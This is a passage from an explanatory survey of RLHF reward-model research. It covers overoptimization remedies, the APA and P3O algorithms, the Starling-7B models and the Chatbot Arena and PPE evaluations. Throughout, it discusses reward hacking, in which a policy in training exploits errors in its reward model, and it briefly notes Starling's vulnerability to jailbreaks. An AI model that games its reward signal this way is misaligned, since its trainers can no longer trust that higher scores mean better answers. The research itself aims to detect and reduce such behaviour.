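They also gave a mathematical reason to doubt that noise is the cause. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, the true reward must keep rising as the learned reward rises. That argument doesn't rule out Zhu's mechanism, in which the noise is far greater for rare answers than for common ones.

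Overfitting and overoptimization are also less closely linked than the example suggests. Gao and colleagues trained reward models for four epochs instead of one and saw no change in the true reward, although one epoch on four times as much data helped substantially. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF rewards length, found no significant drop in reward-model accuracy even after five epochs. Overconfidence can raise the loss without changing which answer scores higher, as in the three-arm example whenever arm 1 wins. A method that lowers the loss may therefore do little to improve the policy.

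Variance still contributes to overoptimization. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studied best-of-n sampling and found overoptimization even without label noise, but more of it with noise or with less data. In some cases the true reward fell from the start, which suggests that the reward model was wrong about ordinary answers as well as rare ones.

### Other remedies

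Ensembles of reward models are meant to reduce variance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under PPO, ensembles prevented overoptimization only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

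Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't reduce some kinds of it, even when the members differ in their pretraining, because an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty with less computation, in a way that resembles Zhu's 2023 penalty. They treat the last layer of the reward model as a fixed set of features and calculate how well the training data cover each answer's features. Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favourable plausible last-layer weights. It also measures the policy's reward relative to a set of reference answers, much as Zhu's 2023 method subtracts a reference vector.

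In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute overoptimization to bias instead. They argue that the same comparisons can support several explanations even when data are plentiful, so a reward model may rely on features such as length that merely correlate with good answers. Their reward model, also called InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short internal code, and training penalizes it for keeping information that doesn't help predict preferences.

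Both groups tested models with about 7 billion parameters on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Method | Opponent | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75.0–18.0 |
| AdvPO | PPO with reference answers | 35.5–25.0 | 55.0–39.0 |
| AdvPO | ensemble of three smaller models | 43.0–30.5 | 77.0–20.0 |
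| InfoRM | standard reward model | 54.5–12.0 | 70.4–11.6 |
| InfoRM | standard reward model with KL penalty | 49.0–19.5 | 68.6–9.8 |
| InfoRM | ensemble | 43.1–23.8 | 61.4–10.5 |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 alone judged InfoRM while GPT-4 and human labellers judged AdvPO. Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries comes from the reference answers, since its margin over PPO falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses them. InfoRM's results don't establish the cause either, because compressing the answers also limits how much noise a model can fit. In simulations, InfoRM stayed stable both with clean labels and with a quarter of them wrong.

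Another remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's current answers, which improves coverage where the policy has moved. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the comparisons in place of people. After one round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, as did restarting the policy from the original model each time. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

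New data don't always help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that, in experiments on clinical counselling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on the bad habits the policy had picked up didn't stop the policy from exploiting it. The reward model's test accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Adding explicit penalties for those habits during training worked better. The problem looks more like bias than a shortage of comparisons.

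### What became of the method

The closest successor to IDS is *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024), whose first author, Paria Rashidinejad, led the 2021 work on pessimism with Zhu. The paper distinguishes two errors that rare comparisons can cause. They can make a poor answer look good by luck, or make a good answer look poor, so that training damages a model that already favoured it. Like IDS, Rashidinejad and Tian's method updates the labels during training, so that untrustworthy comparisons gradually stop having any effect. They object that the label updates in IDS don't guarantee that a policy stays near an initial model that already favours some answers over others. The objection applies mainly to methods like DPO that have no separate reward model, because in standard RLHF, equal learned rewards together with a KL penalty return the original policy.

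Their label updates, combined with a more pessimistic training objective, beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two automated tests of chatbot answers. They don't report a direct comparison with IDS.

Later work on reward models has more often used fixed label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount from the start. *GRAM* (2025) found that it reduced overfitting in reward models that generate text. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a study of reward models for music, smoothing during initial training on machine-made labels raised final accuracy on musical quality from 75.2% to 77.8% and made the results less sensitive to when training stopped. *PerSPL* (2026) comes closer to IDS by alternating between training a reward model and updating labels, but it generates labels for unjudged comparisons and restarts the model each round. No paper from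 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested IDS itself, so there is still no evidence on whether its changing labels work better than fixed smoothing or weight decay in a large reward model.

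## Algorithms, open models and tests of reward models (2023 to 2026)

In a simulation, researchers can check a trained policy against the reward that generated the labels. With real preferences that reward isn't available, so developers need some independent way to find out whether a rise in the learned reward reflects better answers. Zhu and his colleagues evaluated their training algorithms largely by the learned reward, and their open model Starling mainly by GPT-4's ratings. In 2024 they used thousands of human votes to test which reward models produce good policies.

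### Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment

PPO raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that led to more reward than expected. It limits each update by clipping, which removes the incentive to move far from the previous policy in one step. It also subtracts a KL penalty, and many versions adjust the penalty's weight as training proceeds. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, replaced these controls with one squared error. Zhu did the work as an intern at Microsoft. For each token a that the current policy writes after the text s, the loss of their method, APA, is

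( log πθ(a|s) − Adv(s, a)/λ − log π_init(a|s) )²,

averaged over all the tokens. Here πθ is the policy in training and π_init is the policy it started from. The advantage, Adv, estimates how much more reward the policy will get by writing this token than it gets on average from that point.

The loss is zero when the token's log probability has moved from its starting value by exactly Adv/λ. With an advantage of 0.1, the target probability is 1.1 times the starting probability at λ = 1 and 2.7 times at λ = 0.1. If the probability overshoots the target, the loss pushes it back down. The starting policy stays fixed, so small changes can't accumulate over successive rounds, as they can in advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an older method that measures each change from the latest policy.

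The formula leaves out the constant that would make the target probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two tokens each start at 50% and have advantages of 0.1 and −0.1. At λ = 0.1 the targets are 1.36 and 0.18, which no policy can match. The policy that minimises the loss gives the better token 83%, while the properly rescaled target is 88%. Zhu and colleagues argue that the constant is near 1 when advantages are small compared with λ. Their proof that APA reaches its intended target treats the constant as exactly 1.

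APA's target policy is the same one that a KL penalty produces. APA makes drift easier to control, but it doesn't account for how well the comparison data cover an answer. If the reward model overrates a rare answer, APA will also train the model to favor it.

On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, Zhu and colleagues trained policies with 125 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. With the same amount of data, APA reached a higher reward than PPO at every size. Its KL divergence from the starting policy was similar to PPO's or lower, except at 6 billion parameters, where PPO's was slightly lower. PPO's reward fell partway through training in the smaller models but was steadier in the larger ones, so APA's stability advantage may matter less in larger models.

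The learned reward itself fell when PPO declined, so the decline was not reward overoptimization. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the adjustable penalty, which grew to outweigh the reward once the policy had moved far enough. When they removed the penalty from the 125-million-parameter run, PPO reached a higher reward than APA, but with a much larger KL divergence.

These scores came from the reward model that also supplied the training reward, so they show that APA is good at raising a given score, which is useful only if the score is right. Better evidence comes from an experiment on data from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. GPT-4 compared answers from 7-billion-parameter models and preferred APA's to those of both PPO and the starting model.

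APA did badly when it was limited to a fixed set of answers. Its loss applies only to tokens in the data, so nothing stops the policy from drifting toward tokens that aren't there. In ordinary use, the policy keeps generating new answers, so any token it starts to favour soon appears in the data and the loss applies to it.

### Comparing two answers at a time

Another weakness of APA and PPO is that adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt can change training. It shouldn't, because only differences between rewards matter in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

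PPO uses a second network to estimate the average reward for a prompt, then compares each answer's reward with that estimate. Suppose two answers have rewards of 3 and 2 and the estimate is 2.5. PPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. If all rewards for the prompt go up by 100, the two answers exceed the old estimate by 100.5 and 99.5, and PPO pushes toward making both more likely until the second network learns the new average. APA also depends on such an estimate.

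Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, avoid the problem by having the policy write two answers, y₁ and y₂, to each prompt. In its simplest form, their method P3O moves the policy along the average of

½ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) ∇ log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ).

The constant cancels in the subtraction, so in the example the difference is 1 before and after the shift, and P3O makes the same update. Wu and colleagues proved that P3O and DPO have this property and that PPO doesn't. P3O also needs no second network and treats the whole answer as one action, as Zhu's bandit theory does.

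On the Helpful and Harmless data, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's 57.0% of the time and to the starting model's 69.3%. Wu and colleagues also ran DPO online, with the reward model labelling new answers. It reached a slightly higher average reward than P3O but drifted much further from the starting model. DPO won 49.5% of comparisons with P3O when they were scored by the learned reward, but only 45.4% when they were judged by GPT-4. Wu and colleagues concluded that reward scores match GPT-4's preferences only after an adjustment for KL divergence, which suggests that the reward model was less reliable for the policy that had moved further.

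### Starling-7B

In November 2023, Zhu's Berkeley group released Starling-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. Their dataset, Nectar, has 183,000 prompts with seven answers each, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. The answers come from models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral-7B and Llama 2. GPT-4 ranked each set of seven, which gives 21 pairwise comparisons per prompt and about 3.8 million in total.

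GPT-4 tended to rank the first two answers it saw highest. Such position bias can be large. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that changing the order of answers could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions with ChatGPT as the judge. If one model's answers usually came first, a reward model trained on these rankings would learn to prefer that model's style. Shuffling the answers would turn the bias into noise, which would still make the rankings less informative. Zhu's group developed a correction, which The Decoder mentions but doesn't explain.

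The K-wise estimator from Zhu's 2023 theory learns from a whole ranking at once, so it suits rankings of seven answers. In *Starling-RM-34B*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues report using it for the larger of their two reward models, which has 34 billion parameters. They warn that the model probably shares GPT-4's preference for longer answers and certain formats.

The first Starling release started from an open model called OpenChat 3.5 and used APA with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Zhu, Frick and colleagues, in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, report these results:

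| Test | OpenChat 3.5 | Starling-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.81 | 8.09 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 88.51% | 91.99% |
| MMLU (knowledge, percent correct) | 64.3 | 63.9 |

At the time, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher than Starling on MT-Bench. But GPT-4 judges both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and it had also ranked the training data. The gains therefore show that training brought Starling closer to what GPT-4 prefers, but not that people would prefer the new answers, or how much of the gain came from length and format. Starling's score fell slightly on MMLU, which has fixed correct answers. The developers wrote that the training mainly improved style, including helpfulness and safety, and that human raters might disagree with GPT-4.

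Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) rated Starling at 1083 from 2,250 votes and OpenChat 3.5 at 1077 from 4,662. A 6-point gap means that Starling should win about 51% of the time against OpenChat 3.5. With so few votes, the standard error of the gap is roughly 9 points, so the results are consistent with no improvement. Starling had also scored higher on MT-Bench than Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a much larger open model, by 8.09 to 7.89, but its Arena rating was 22 points lower.

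The second release, Starling-LM-7B-beta, scored 8.12 on MT-Bench. Zhu, Frick and colleagues trained it with PPO and the 34-billion-parameter reward model, and they give no reason for dropping APA (*Starling-LM-7B-beta*). They also started from a newer version of OpenChat, so the result can't show which algorithm is better. It is also slightly unclear which algorithm trained the first release, because the files in berkeley-nest's *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* repository came from a checkpoint with "ppo" in its name, though this may be only a leftover label.

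### Human votes as a yardstick

Zhu co-authored *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which reports that its voting site had collected over 240,000 votes and that they agreed well with expert ratings. Voters see the models' names only after choosing, so a model's reputation can't influence them. The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF also uses, but it assigns one reward to each chatbot rather than to each answer.

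Chatbot Arena votes take time to collect, so Zhu and others also built Arena-Hard, an automated test that uses difficult prompts from the site. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement with Arena rankings at a cost of $20 per model. The test predicts the leaderboard well, but it also reproduces any faults in the leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes one such fault. Some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, for the same reason that picking the arm with the highest average failed in the bandit problems Zhu studied in 2021. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of that gain could be real if the versions differ in quality, and new votes after release would reduce the part due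 to luck.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that voters on the site have become more demanding over time. If so, a reward model that matches one year's votes may match the next year's less well.

### Which tests predict the trained policy

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of comparisons. Starling's larger reward model agreed with 80.7% of human choices in an older sample of Arena conversations but with only 62.9% in a 2024 sample of answers from 20 strong models.

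The 2024 sample is part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a set of tests designed to predict how good a policy each reward model would produce. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu co-authored, presents these tests. One part of PPE has 16,038 votes from 6,120 people. Frick and colleagues used these votes to measure how accurate each reward model was, how well it reproduced people's ranking of the 20 chatbots, and whether it was overconfident.

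The other part has 2,555 prompts in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, with 32 answers to each. A program checks every answer, so style can't affect the label. Frick and colleagues measured both accuracy and the results of best-of-n sampling with up to 32 answers. On the coding problems, many reward models picked worse answers as n grew, which is overoptimization on a small scale.

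Frick and colleagues then used reward models to train policies, which earlier tests of reward models had not done. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each of the nine datasets with DPO, put the copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, and collected 12,190 votes.

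| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Human rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| *No further training* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
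| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models from among the popular and high-scoring ones, but four of them, including the largest, produced no improvement. The best policy should beat the untrained model about 55% of the time. The two Athene reward models at the top come from Nexusflow, Zhu's company, and share several authors with the PPE paper. Blind voting keeps that conflict of interest from biasing the ratings, but it could still have influenced the choice of metrics.

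A reward model's accuracy on individual human votes predicted the ratings best. How well it reproduced the overall ranking of chatbots barely predicted them, perhaps because a reward model can rank the chatbots correctly on average while misjudging many single answers, and DPO trains on single answers. Scores on RewardBench, the main earlier test, correlated negatively with the ratings among these top models. Of the checkable subjects, mathematics predicted the ratings best.

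A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompt also tended to predict the ratings better than its average score did. The correlation reached 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used accuracy as the metric and gave most weight to the weakest categories. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. This fits Zhu's 2023 theory, in which one badly estimated feature was enough to make the learner choose a bad answer.

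However, Frick and colleagues' overall correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine policies, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many metrics on the same nine policies, so the best correlation is probably inflated by chance. Such figures can also depend heavily on one reward model. The correlation between the table's two columns drops from about 0.6 to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

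The training method also limits the result. DPO trained the policies on a fixed set of answers from the original model, which gave them less opportunity to find the reward model's errors than PPO would have. Frick and colleagues say the best-of-n measures may matter more for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization. They also tested only one starting model.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also questions whether accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons predicts a policy's performance. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) goes further and argues that accuracy is too coarse because it counts every error as harmful, even though errors affect training differently. Training is unaffected if a reward model misranks two bad answers that the policy never writes, but overrating one answer that the policy can easily learn to write may determine the outcome. A better test would give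 more weight to errors on answers the policy is likely to write as it trains, though these are hard to predict.

In these works Zhu and his co-authors treat safety mostly as a property of single answers. For example, they tested the safety of Starling's reward models by checking whether each model scored a safe answer higher than an unsafe one. They report that the larger model did so in 78.2% of cases. Starling itself remained vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because its training hadn't covered them. Zhu and his co-authors say little here about longer-term risks from more capable AI.
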